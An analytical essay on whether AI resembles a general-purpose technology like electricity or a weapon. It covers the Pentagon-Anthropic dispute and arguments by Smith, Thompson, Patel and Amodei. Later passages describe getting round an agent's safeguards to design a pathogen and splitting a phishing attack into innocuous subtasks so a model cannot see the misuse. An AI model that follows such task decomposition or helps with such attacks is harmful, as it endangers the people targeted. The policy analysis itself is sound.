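# Whether general-purpose technologies cause harm differently from weapons, and what follows for AI

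## General-purpose technologies, weapons and the steps between them

Electricity, industrial chemistry and the internal combustion engine are general-purpose technologies, which most of the economy and most armies run on. Weapons have a narrower purpose, which is to hurt or destroy. Artificial intelligence (AI) resembles electricity in the breadth of its uses, but some of its developers compare its dangers to those of nuclear weapons. Whether AI is closer to a general-purpose technology or a weapon bears on who may own it, who is responsible for the harm it contributes to, and whether it could threaten humanity as a whole.

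The question is older than AI, and the atomic bomb is a good first case. The bomb that destroyed Hiroshima required nuclear physics, precision machine tools and a great deal of electricity. The Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme, built three huge plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. According to the National Park Service's *Enriching Uranium*, they ran solely to separate the rare isotope uranium-235 from the common uranium-238 until the material was rich enough for a bomb. Kenneth Nichols, the project's district engineer, wrote in his autobiography that Oak Ridge consumed one-seventh of the electricity generated in the United States. A sign at the site repeats the figure, and its text is reproduced in the National Park Service's *Oak Ridge Wayside*.

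Nichols's figure is too high by a factor of about sixteen. Cameron Reed checked the records for *Kilowatts to Kilotons* and found that in August 1945, the peak month, Oak Ridge used about 200 million of the some 22,700 million kilowatt-hours generated nationally, or 0.9 percent. Nichols may have been thinking of the regional supplier, the Tennessee Valley Authority, since Oak Ridge could draw about an eighth of its capacity. Even so, by the end of July 1945 Y-12, the largest consumer of the three plants, had used roughly a hundred times the energy that the Hiroshima bomb released.

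Few people call electricity a weapon, even though it was used to make the atomic bomb. Bomb-making took only 1 percent of American electricity, but Y-12 could not run without it. Whether a connection between power stations and Hiroshima seems absurd or undeniable depends on which of these facts a person has in mind.

AI can be seen as either a weapon or a general-purpose technology. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has compared it in a single sentence to nuclear weapons, which reshaped geopolitics, and to the industrial revolution, which affected every economic and social issue.

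### Basic terms

The term "general-purpose technology" comes from economics. Its usual definition goes back to Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, a 1992 working paper that the *Journal of Econometrics* published in 1995. The paper gives three criteria, which Jovanovic and Rousseau later restated more simply: the technology spreads to most sectors, it improves over time and so keeps getting cheaper for its users, and it makes further invention easier in the sectors that adopt it. Guided missiles may improve from year to year, but they fail the other two criteria because sectors such as dairy farming and health care have no use for them. The third criterion matters most for the question of harm, because nobody can list in advance the inventions that a general-purpose technology will lead to, and some of them will probably be harmful.

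An enabling technology makes some other act or device possible or easier. All general-purpose technologies are enabling, but many enabling technologies are narrow. The magnetic separators at Y-12, for example, enabled a bomb and very little else during the war. So when Megan Lamberth and Paul Scharre call AI a "general-purpose enabling technology" in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, they are saying both that it has many uses and that it is a step removed from any particular use.

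"Weapon" is harder to define. In the narrow sense, it means an object designed mainly to harm. British law is broader: under the *Prevention of Crime Act 1953*, an offensive weapon is any article that someone has made or adapted for causing injury, or that the person carrying it intends to use that way. The Sentencing Council's *Knives and offensive weapons* gives knuckledusters as an example of an article made for causing injury, and a hammer or a baseball bat as articles that become offensive weapons only when the carrier intends to injure someone with them. In the law of armed conflict, the International Committee of the Red Cross treats a weapon as equipment that states or armed groups supply to their forces for violent action, but it adds that one cannot separate the lawfulness of a weapon from the lawfulness of its use.

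If a user's intent to harm is enough to make an object a weapon, anything heavy or sharp qualifies, and the word no longer distinguishes a bomb from a power station. The argument about AI needs a narrower sense of "weapon", one that covers things designed to do harm and excludes tools like hammers, even though a hammer can be "used as a weapon".

The meaning of "dual use" has widened in much the same way. The term first covered nuclear materials that could be used for either power generation or bombs, according to the University of Oxford's *Weapons or wonders*. European Union law now applies it to any item, including software, with both civil and military uses (EUR-Lex, *Dual-use export controls*). Riebe, Schmid and Reuter (2026) also count technology that can become part of an improvised weapon. The civil-military distinction is a poor guide to harm, because a field hospital is military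 but harms nobody, while a terrorist's home laboratory is civilian. For questions about harm, it is better to call a technology dual use when it has both beneficial and harmful uses.

That definition is too broad, because nearly everything meets it. In *A note on the definition of "dual use"*, John Forge (2010) applies the term to research and finished objects as well as technologies. He proposes that the classification should depend on whether people actually have the capacity and willingness to put the thing to bad ends, since the mere possibility of misuse is not enough. A technology's status can then change without any change in the technology itself, because a new group has learned how to misuse it or has acquired a motive.

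An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential. Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity?* quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's definition, a risk that "threatens the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". *What is existential security?* explains that this includes not only extinction but also a collapse or a dystopia from which humanity never recovers. A war could kill hundreds of millions of people without being an existential catastrophe, if the survivors rebuilt.

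An existential risk factor raises the probability of an existential catastrophe without itself being the catastrophe. Andy Fitch, interviewing Ord, described such factors as things that would not destroy humanity but could leave it much more vulnerable to something that might. Accumulative risk differs in that many smaller harms build on one another, with no single decisive event.

Philosophers have not settled the definition of existential catastrophe. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Hilary Greaves (2023) surveys the options and discusses whether a definition should look back at what humanity in fact lost or forward from an event to what humanity could then expect. This choice matters for technologies in particular because, on a forward-looking definition, the spread of a sufficiently dangerous invention might count as a catastrophe before anyone had died from it.

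### Where the categories run together

A rifle is a weapon by design, even if many owners only ever fire one at paper targets. Nobody designs trucks to kill, but a driver can steer one into a crowd without any further invention or modification. The economist Noah Smith makes the point with cars in Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?* (2026). He thinks societies let the public own them because treating cars like guns would wreck the economy. If he is right, cars stay out of the weapons category in practice because they are useful, which is a matter of degree.

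General-purpose technologies can also become weapons over time. Smith updated his essay with a comment from a reader, who pointed out that radio-controlled model aircraft, once a hobby, gave rise to the military drones that now strike oil refineries and radar stations. The hobbyists weren't making weapons, and it is hard to say when the activity became weapons development. One candidate is when someone first put an explosive charge under the wing, but most of the engineering was done by then.

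Most power reactors run on uranium fuel with three to five percent uranium-235, and a modern bomb takes around 90 percent. The same enrichment process, continued for longer, turns the first into the second. Nuclear regulators still draw a line at 20 percent, above which they call the material highly enriched and guard it far more strictly. A difference of degree can therefore support a sharp rule, so having such a rule doesn't prove that there is a sharp natural boundary.

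AI mixes several of these cases. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *What Is Anthropic Thinking?*, that AI is like a factory that turns out cars, scooters, animals and nuclear weapons all at once. He said that earlier industries built specific technologies for specific purposes, which was in many ways simpler. A factory owner can shut down the line that makes the weapons, but it is an open question how cleanly a developer can remove one dangerous skill from a model while keeping the useful skills close to it.

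### From technology to harm

A general technology makes a specific capability possible, someone uses that capability to build a weapon, and someone decides to use the weapon, which causes the harm. For Hiroshima, the general technology was electricity (along with much else), the capability was separating uranium isotopes in bulk, the weapon was the bomb, and the American government decided to use it. Different people acted at each step, and most of those who generated power for Oak Ridge did not know what it was for.

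An intervening actor is a person whose free choice stands between someone's contribution and the harm. There were many such people between the power engineers' work and the harm, but hardly any after the officer released the bomb. Uplift is how much a tool raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with the other means available. It mostly concerns the early steps in the chain, where someone is trying to acquire a capability or build a device. Even a very clever tool can provide close to zero uplift if a library would have done as well.

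Rules can apply to any of the steps, and it matters which. Lamberth and Scharre classify arms control in a similar way. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty restricts access to the underlying technology. The bans on landmines and cluster munitions don't restrict the technology but prohibit making or stockpiling the weapon, and other agreements govern only a weapon's use in war. A rule that is too narrow can fail to prevent the harm. Before the First World War, the European powers had outlawed poison gas only when it was released from projectiles, so the German army was technically within the rule when it released chlorine from canisters at Ypres.

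The chain is not always complete. The truck attack skips the weapon-building step, and AI might shorten the chain in other places. Smith worries mainly about AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out a task over many steps. He argues that a chatbot can explain to an attacker how to do something, but an agent might do much of it for them, in which case the capability and the weapon would no longer have to come from separate people. Misalignment, in which an AI system acts against the intentions of its developer or user, could remove the human decision as well. Electricity offers no precedent for either change, so the comparison between AI and electricity works best when a person uses AI as a tool, and gets weaker the more of the chain an AI system can carry out by itself.

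### What "differ in kind" can mean

People who say that general-purpose technologies differ in kind from weapons may be making any of four claims, and they often switch between them without saying so.

The claim that general-purpose technologies cause harm differently from weapons is sometimes about the causal route. A bomb harms people by doing what it was designed to do, while electricity harms them only through further inventions and other people's choices. This claim is empirical, and one can check it case by case by counting the steps between the technology and the harm.

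A separate claim, about moral responsibility, is that people who make or supply an enabling technology bear a different kind of blame from those who make weapons, or no blame at all. Forge, for example, has argued in other work that designing weapons is wrong in itself, which would put arms makers in a separate moral category regardless of what a particular customer did.

The law need not follow either of these. Legislatures and courts decide who needs a licence, who goes to prison and who pays damages, and they may draw their lines for reasons of proof or convenience. Under the 1953 Act, for example, a knuckleduster is an offensive weapon whatever its owner has in mind, but for a hammer the prosecution has to show intent.

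Two ways to control harm are nonproliferation, which limits who can obtain a technology, and resilience, which strengthens potential targets and the capacity to recover from an attack. Whether nonproliferation suits weapons and resilience suits technologies that everybody uses depends on supply and cost as much as on the kind of technology.

One can accept some of these claims and reject others. A chemical company that keeps selling to a buyer it suspects of making nerve gas is several steps away from any victim, but most people would still blame it. A city can put up steel posts to stop truck attacks without blaming the truck makers. A technology can also have many uses and still depend on an input that governments can control. Lamberth and Scharre doubt that any regime could "bottle up" AI as a whole, because it is general-purpose, but they think governments could restrict the advanced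 chips needed to train the largest models, much as they restrict nuclear materials.

Three views dominate the debate. The first is that AI as powerful as a nuclear weapon is a matter for the state, whatever its other uses. Smith holds this view, as does Ben Thompson in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment* (2026), written during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models. The second is that AI is closer to electricity or to industrialisation itself. It is held by Scharre, who wrote in CNAS's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that "AI is not a weapon", and by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* (2026). Patel concludes that governments should ban particular destructive uses and not take over the general technology, while Scharre, in his article with Lamberth, also sees promise in restricting the chips behind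 it. The third view is that a technology need not be a weapon to endanger humanity's future, because it can make other catastrophes more likely or cause many smaller harms that add up.

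## The view that powerful AI should be treated as a weapon

In his 2000 essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, wrote that building nuclear weapons had required rare raw materials and protected information. Biological and chemical weapons programmes had also tended to be large undertakings. He thought the technologies of the new century (genetics, nanotechnology and robotics) would need neither large facilities nor rare materials. Their abuses would be "widely within reach of individuals or small groups", who, with the right knowledge, could do what had once required a state.

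Joy's argument holds even though his three fields are not weapons in the narrow sense (nobody designed genetics to hurt people). It is about how many people can cause destruction on a given scale, and a tool's main purpose doesn't determine that. Amodei quotes the passage at length in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* and applies it to AI. The kind of catastrophe Joy had in mind has not happened in the twenty-five years since he wrote, which counts against his timing at least. Amodei's explanation is that the materials for biological weapons did become easier to get, but making the weapons still takes enormous expertise, which he fears AI will supply.

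When that essay appeared, Amodei's company was already arguing with the American military about who sets the limits on military AI. That dispute prompted both Ben Thompson's essay and Noah Smith's.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In July 2025 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The company's terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped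 most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. It thought Claude was too unreliable for autonomous killing and that surveillance law did not yet account for what AI makes possible.

On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, met Amodei and his colleagues. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called their concerns understandable, and gave them three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If they still refused, he would label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. They refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and Hegseth announced the label. Hegseth accused the company of wanting "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military" and forbade military contractors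 to do any business with it.

In 2010, Congress created the power that Hegseth invoked, to keep saboteurs out of sensitive military systems. The statute defines the risk as the possibility that an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert such a system. Scott Alexander pointed out in *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that the government had previously used the label only for foreign companies such as Huawei.

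Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two different statutes, and the courts reached different results. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on nearly all its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. Once a model is on the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic cannot see it, change it or switch it off, and the government had by then conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Joel Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, objected in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that she had given too little weight to the uncertainty created when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful military uses.

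The federal appeals court in Washington was more sympathetic to the Pentagon from the start. In April it refused to suspend the second designation, after weighing the financial harm to one company against having judges manage the supply of "vital AI technology" in wartime, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that two of the three judges asked at the May hearing whether a court could second-guess Hegseth at all. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority held that Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply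 chain risk* (2026). The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, wrote that the law does not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, the company warned that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, wrote on 20 November that the full court would probably agree, because it has overturned rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

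Both cases were about whether the military could trust a supplier that set conditions, not whether AI is a weapon. A radio manufacturer that wanted a say in which missions used its radios would have raised the same problem. By contrast, the threat to use the Defense Production Act implied that the country could not do without Claude. The claim that AI is like a weapon needs an argument beyond this dispute, and Thompson and Smith each offered one.

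### Private power and the state

At Davos in January 2026, Amodei said that letting Nvidia sell advanced AI chips to China was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". Ben Thompson, who writes about the technology business, asked in Stratechery what would follow if that were literally true.

Thompson argues from international relations. International law has force only where somebody can enforce it, he says, so what a country may do depends on its power. Nuclear weapons shift that power, which is why the United States can bomb Iran but has to be far more careful with nuclear-armed North Korea. If AI is as important as nuclear weapons, a company that controls the best AI is building a base of power that might one day rival the American military. Thompson thinks the government could not tolerate this, so Anthropic would have to leave the final say over its models to Congress and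 the President, or else expect the government to destroy the company or remove Amodei. He grants that current models are obviously nowhere near that powerful, but his argument is about how powerful Amodei himself says they will become.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had said much the same in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He thought it insane that the American government would let a San Francisco startup develop superintelligence, and asked readers to imagine that the country had developed the atomic bomb by letting Uber improvise. Private firms did help build the bomb. Tennessee Eastman, a chemical company, ran the Y-12 plant at Oak Ridge, but it did so for the government and had no say in what happened to the uranium it enriched.

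Smith argues in Noahpinion that a state without a monopoly on force cannot make laws or protect anybody, which is why Americans may own guns but not tanks with working main guns. A private owner of one nuclear bomb could not defeat the army, but the army could not stop that owner from destroying a city. People in the AI industry, including Amodei, expect their models to become at least as powerful as such a bomb, so Smith thinks they are in effect asking the state to let companies own nuclear weapons.

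Rob Wiblin (2026), who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, made two objections to Thompson. The first is that Thompson treats a prediction as a justification. Governments may well crush private rivals, but that doesn't mean anyone should accept it. The second is that the government had not behaved as though it feared a private nuclear arsenal. If it had feared one, it would have worried about the whole industry, including OpenAI and xAI, and about Chinese spies stealing the designs, and it would have asked Congress for new powers. Instead, it punished Anthropic over the terms of a contract while, according to Wiblin, accepting from OpenAI conditions on ending the contract that it had called intolerable from Anthropic.

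Judge Lin's findings support Wiblin on this point. On 4 March, after the designation had been signed, the Pentagon's negotiator wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close". By April, White House officials and Anthropic were discussing how to work together on Mythos, the company's new model.

Thompson could answer that the motives of particular officials in 2026 are irrelevant, because he was describing what any state would do once AI became powerful enough. He also has a better reply on justification than Wiblin allows. His essay ends by asking for new laws and stronger accountable oversight, arguing that Congress and the President, unlike Amodei, answer to voters. Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons company Anduril, makes this argument more forcefully. Even an apparently simple condition, such as permitting autonomous systems only for defence, requires someone to decide what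 counts as autonomous and what counts as defence, and Luckey thinks elected leaders should make those decisions. Wiblin concedes that this might be a good reason for the Pentagon to find another supplier, but denies that it justifies forcing an unwilling company to do the work. He cites a poll in which Americans were almost twice as likely to favour letting AI companies restrict military use as to oppose it.

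Whether or not that argument succeeds, it is about who should be in charge. Thompson says very little about how AI would hurt anyone, and his reasoning would apply to anything that gave a private company comparable power over the state. One of Smith's readers made the comparison with Starlink, Elon Musk's satellite internet service, complaining that Musk was "basically conducting foreign policy" by choosing who could use it. If a communications network like Starlink can raise the same worry, the worry doesn't show that AI is a weapon.

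Thompson's other opinions confirm that he doesn't think of AI as a weapon. He favours open models, which anyone can download, because he expects AI to be the best defence against AI and because closed systems would give their owners too much power. Nobody uses that reasoning to recommend publishing nuclear bomb designs. He also opposes cutting China off from advanced chips. China has a strong interest in leaving Taiwan alone while it needs chips from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer. If AI were as decisive as nuclear weapons, a China without it would have good reason to destroy TSMC so that nobody else had it either. Thompson therefore accepts the nuclear comparison on whether a company may defy the state, but rejects the nonproliferation policy that usually goes with it. His position is consistent if he fears concentrated power, but it doesn't support rules that would keep AI away from ordinary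 users, as treating it as a weapon normally would.

### Agents that act for their users

Smith's argument about ordinary users rests on his distinction between chatbots, which explain, and agents, which act. He thought it made little sense to call a chatbot a weapon, but that this changed when agents became reliable over long tasks. His example is a teenager called Eric, furious after a rejection, who finds instructions online for getting round an agent's safeguards. Eric tells the agent to design a deadlier form of Covid with a long incubation period, find a laboratory to make it, and have a sample sent to his house. Smith also lists less exotic possibilities. Agents might hack cars to crash them, turn industrial robots on people, or send military units false reports that they are under attack.

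He thinks governments haven't regulated AI agents as weapons mainly because nobody has yet used one for a massacre. Few people thought of airliners as weapons before September 2001.

Smith is right to call an agent a weapon, but only in the broad sense that includes a hammer. A hammer adds force to what its owner was already going to do, whereas the agent in Smith's example works out how to make a virus, plans the job and deals with the supplier. Its user, Eric, would once have had to become an expert or recruit one to do all this. The agent is more like an accomplice than a gun, and it may be worse than a gun because it can be copied and is available for a subscription fee.

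Even so, Eric needs somebody at the laboratory to make the virus and mail it, and that person is an intervening actor who could refuse. Whether they would refuse depends partly on how carefully laboratories check orders. Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 companies that make DNA to order fulfilled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus, and American law does not require them to screen orders. A DNA sequence is still a long way from a working virus, and most of the remaining work is manual and requires equipment. But the study suggests that some of the people Eric needs would not realize they were helping him make a virus.

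Smith concedes that cars stay legal because they are so useful, and this matters more to his argument than he seems to realise. He makes the same point about agents, saying that keeping them from ordinary people would mean giving up enormous gains in productivity. So in Smith's view, a technology's generality increases what we lose by controlling it but doesn't make it any less dangerous.

If that is right, whether to treat AI as a weapon depends on weighing benefits against drawbacks, and the answer may differ from the one for guns or tanks. Societies regulate cars by licensing drivers, registering vehicles and setting safety standards. Smith complains that agents have reached the public with "no licensing requirements, monitoring, or centralized control", and drivers are already subject to roughly the first two. A reader could accept everything he says about Eric and conclude that AI needs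 something like driver licensing.

Smith would probably reply that the scale is different. A driver can kill dozens of people before the police stop him, but Smith thinks a hundred engineered viruses released together could bring down civilisation. No productivity gain would make up for that. Strict control also doesn't have to mean giving up the benefits. Governments guard enriched uranium without giving up nuclear power, and they did not first have to decide whether uranium was "really" a weapon. This seems to me the best case for the view, and it depends on two claims that Smith mostly assumes: that AI agents can take an unskilled person most of the way to mass killing, and that governments can find something in AI to guard as they guard highly enriched uranium.

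### Motive and ability

Amodei has thought most about people who lack technical skill. He argues that killing on a large scale requires both motive and ability, which rarely coincide, and that people with the ability may even be less likely to have the motive. Somebody able to release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career and a disciplined temperament, and therefore a lot to lose. The "disturbed loner" who might want to release one usually can't. AI could change this by giving the loner a virologist's skills.

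An example with invented numbers shows why this would matter. Suppose that in a country of 100 million adults, one in 100,000 wants to kill on a huge scale and one in 10,000 knows how. If the two traits are unrelated, the expected number of people with both is 0.1, and it is lower if experts are less likely than average to want this. Now suppose that an AI model gives the skill to one adult in ten, regardless of character. The expected number rises a thousandfold to 100, although nobody has become more malicious.

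Real models have not yet done anything so dramatic. Amodei reports that Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 showed AI perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas, though doubling a very small chance leaves it very small. He expects the effect to grow. He worries less about any particular fact a model might disclose than about its ability to keep someone going through weeks of work, spotting mistakes as patient technical support would. By January 2026 he thought that models without safeguards might soon guide a person with a science degree in another field through the whole process of producing a biological weapon.

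Amodei reads three historical cases as evidence that contagious weapons were beyond even capable attackers, but the cases fit this argument unevenly. Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, was a gifted mathematician who evaded the FBI for nearly twenty years, but he chose to send bombs to individuals. Bruce Ivins, whom Amodei describes as apparently responsible for the anthrax letters of 2001, worked in biodefence and had the skill, but he did not use a contagious disease. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had both motive and skilled members, and its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed 14 people. These cases are also compatible with the view that very few people want to kill indiscriminately, or that making and spreading a contagious weapon is hard for reasons that expert advice would not fix, and three cases are too few to decide between these explanations.

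Amodei sees part of this problem. He writes that the best objection to his argument, though one he has rarely heard, is that people who could use AI this way may not do it. A plague is likely to infect the person who releases it, can't easily be aimed at chosen victims, and doesn't suit the military fantasies of many violent people. Months of careful work might also defeat the patience of someone in a rage, like Eric in Smith's story, even with AI's help. Amodei thinks an attack is unlikely to come as soon as one becomes widely possible. But he considers it reckless to rely on murderers' preferences, since these can change and it would take only one attacker among millions of users over several years. Ideologically driven groups such as the September 11 hijackers have also shown that they can be very patient.

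That reply is a persuasive argument for precaution, but it doesn't imply that AI as a whole should be treated like a weapon, and Amodei doesn't propose that. He wants developers to train their models to refuse such requests and to use separate filters to block dangerous answers. In some of Anthropic's models, these filters account for nearly 5 percent of running costs. He supports laws that make companies disclose their safety practices, perhaps followed soon by narrower rules on biological weapons, and he wants more research into vaccines, air purification and early detection. These measures target a few dangerous capabilities and leave the rest of the technology on sale. This puts him close to Dwarkesh Patel, who rejects the weapon comparison.

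Amodei and Thompson both use nuclear comparisons, but their views differ more than this suggests. In the same essay, Amodei writes that people should probably worry "substantially more" about governments and other powerful actors using AI to seize or keep power than about lone killers. Autocracies have always needed many people to carry out their orders, and some of those people refuse, but an army of autonomous drones would not. Giving the state control of AI, as Thompson recommends, might keep it away from Eric, but it would strengthen the actor Amodei fears most.

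Smith answers that there are only two possibilities: either the state controls the most powerful AI or a few company bosses become warlords. He prefers the state. Thompson would add that if existing law lets the government abuse AI, Congress should change it. Both answers assume that a state armed with such AI would still have to obey its legislature.

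## The view that enabling technologies differ in kind from weapons

Military analysts objected to treating AI as a weapon years before the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic. They criticized the phrase "AI arms race", which officials and journalists had begun to use for the competition between the United States and China. Heather Roff, then a researcher at the University of Cambridge, argued in 2019 that countries were competing to research and adopt a technology across their whole economies as well as in warfare, and that this "is not really an arms race". *Dealing realistically with the artificial intelligence revolution* (Mecklin, 2019) quotes her warning that governments that believed the military label might adopt policies that deepened the rivalry and made a real war more likely.

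Paul Scharre took up Roff's argument two years later. In his CNAS article, the source of the line that AI is not a weapon, he quotes her and compares AI to electricity, the internal combustion engine or computer networks rather than to a missile or a tank. Most of his evidence concerns military spending. He uses the scholar Michael Wallace's definition of an arms race, in which military budgets grow by more than 10 percent a year, compared with a normal rate of 4 to 5 percent. By one estimate, the Pentagon's spending on AI research in 2020 was $5 billion, about 0.7 percent of its budget. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre put the share at roughly 1 percent.

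These figures are good evidence that there was no arms race in AI, but they don't show that AI isn't a weapon. The narrow definition of a weapon more or less rules AI out. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* makes the related point that the leading AI companies are not building weapons and measure their success in revenue and market share.

Scharre never concluded from this that AI was safe. He worried that rival militaries would automate until battles moved too fast for commanders to control, and would rush untested systems into service. His comparison with industry also gives reason for concern. Between 1830 and 1890, output per person more than doubled in Britain and Germany, which industrialised early, but rose by only 7 percent in Russia. Europe made about a quarter of the world's manufactured goods in 1790 and 62 percent in 1900, and by 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled over 80 percent of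 the world's land. Scharre uses these numbers to argue that civilian uses of AI may matter more to national power than military ones. They also show that a technology can contribute to conquest on an enormous scale without being a weapon.

### Patel's argument from industrialisation

Dwarkesh Patel gave the fullest statement of this view in March 2026, in reply to Ben Thompson and Leopold Aschenbrenner. His argument has four premises and a conclusion:

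1. A nuclear bomb is a self-contained weapon that does one thing.
2. AI is closer to industrialisation, which transformed the whole economy and had thousands of applications in every sector.
3. Industrialisation also produced terrible weapons, including aerial bombing, chemical weapons and eventually nuclear weapons.
4. Free societies responded by banning or regulating those particular uses, and did not give the state control over industry as a whole.
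5. Governments should therefore ban AI's destructive uses and should not take over AI itself.

Patel uses the third premise to answer the objection that AI will produce superhuman hackers and robot armies and so can't be left to private companies. He replies that the same reasoning would have let a nineteenth-century government seize any factory and ruin any manufacturer who refused its terms. He would ban uses of AI that would be unacceptable if a human did the same thing, such as launching a cyberattack. He also wants laws against the government's own abuses, above all mass surveillance.

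Patel uses the fourth premise to move from a comparison to a policy, but the premise is open to dispute because governments have also restricted ingredients and equipment. It also describes only what societies did, so to reach his conclusion Patel must also assume that this approach worked well enough and would work again for AI.

Patel also rejects the nuclear comparison because Anthropic had competitors. Thompson had imagined a single company that built nuclear weapons and dictated terms to the military, but Patel says the Pentagon could have signed a voluntary contract with any of about half a dozen other companies. He concedes that he would change his mind if only one organisation could build the robot armies and the superhuman hackers, and if people had reason to fear that it would use its lead to take over the world. It would then be unacceptable for that organisation to be a private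 company. He expects many companies to compete at every stage of the AI supply chain, and he thinks this is where he really disagrees with the other side.

That concession weakens Patel's argument more than he seems to notice. In the situation he describes, AI would be as general as it is now, with the same thousands of applications, yet he would not leave it in private hands. So AI's likeness to industrialisation is a reason against state control only as long as power over the technology is widely spread. Much of his disagreement with Thompson is therefore about how the AI market will develop.

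Competition also makes Patel's bans harder to enforce. He expects that within twelve months almost anyone will be able to train an AI as good as today's best. He concludes that if three companies refuse to help a government spy on its citizens, the government will find a fourth. A criminal whom the leading companies turn away could presumably do the same.

A month later Patel argued nearly the opposite. In an interview with Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he pressed Huang about selling chips to China. Patel compared computing power to enriched uranium and said that it "is not a nuclear weapon, but it enables a weapon of a kind". Huang replied that one might as well say this about microprocessors, memory chips or electricity. Patel pointed out that the United States does restrict exports of the technology for making the most advanced memory chips.

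An interviewer may argue a case he only half believes, and the two positions are compatible anyway, because a government can keep an important input from a rival country without taking over the domestic companies that use it. But Huang's answer works only if being general-purpose is enough to exempt a technology from control, and the memory chip rules show that the American government doesn't think it is.

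### The argument from context

Huang also said that finding bugs in software is what AI is supposed to do. Programmers who want to fix bugs and hackers who want to use them to break in do the same kind of search. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, made a more general version of this argument in a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that whether a capability is harmful depends on its context, which an AI model often doesn't have.

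Their example is phishing, in which an attacker sends a message that tricks somebody into revealing a password or opening a harmful file. Suppose the attacker wants to get into a large company and writes a program that gives an AI model one small task at a time. The model first collects personal details from social media profiles, as a recruiter might. It then picks out employees who share a lot about themselves in public, which a salesperson might also want to know. Next it writes each of them a friendly email about their current project, with an urgent deadline and a link. The link leads to a page that steals their passwords, which the attacker uses to get into their accounts.

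The email itself contains nothing malicious. The harm comes from the web page, which the model never sees, and from the plan connecting the steps, which exists only in the attacker's program. The two put it more bluntly in an earlier piece, AI as Normal Technology's *AI safety is not a model property*: "phishing emails are just regular emails". To make a model refuse to write phishing emails, a developer would have to make it refuse to write emails at all.

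Narayanan and Kapoor's example is weakest where it includes the use of stolen passwords among the tasks that are not inherently malicious. Entering a password is innocent in itself, but a model has enough context to recognize the misuse if its input shows that the password was stolen. The attacker therefore has to disguise that step as a routine login or do it without the model.

Developers could try to supply the missing context by letting a model read a user's messages and search history. Narayanan and Kapoor think this would make things worse, because it breaks the basic security rule that a program should access only what its task requires, and it creates new ways for private data to leak. They would put the main defences where the attack arrives. Mail filters, browser warnings and staff training work against phishing whether a person or a machine wrote the message.

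This argument adds an explanation, missing from Scharre and Patel, of why the difference might be one of kind. A bomb destroys whatever is near it, regardless of who sets it off or why. In the phishing attack, the harm comes from how someone combined harmless parts, so a developer can inspect every part and find nothing to remove.

Narayanan and Kapoor allow a few exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are wrong whatever anyone does with them. They originally listed intimate images made without the subject's consent as another. Then a reader pointed out that a model can't determine whether the subject has consented, so these images are a good example of the rule. Many developers block all nude images anyway and consider the loss acceptable, whereas no developer could sell a model that was blocked from writing emails. So blocking a capability may be reasonable even when a model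 can't distinguish good uses from bad ones. That depends on how much legitimate use is lost with it, which is a difference of degree.

AI agents cause more problems for the argument, which assumes that the attacker holds the plan and the model receives only fragments. Someone who gives an agent the whole job also gives it the plan. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI* reports that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the company's Mythos model to find software flaws that would let an attacker run code on someone else's machine. They left it running overnight and by morning had a complete, working exploit, a program that uses such a flaw to break in.

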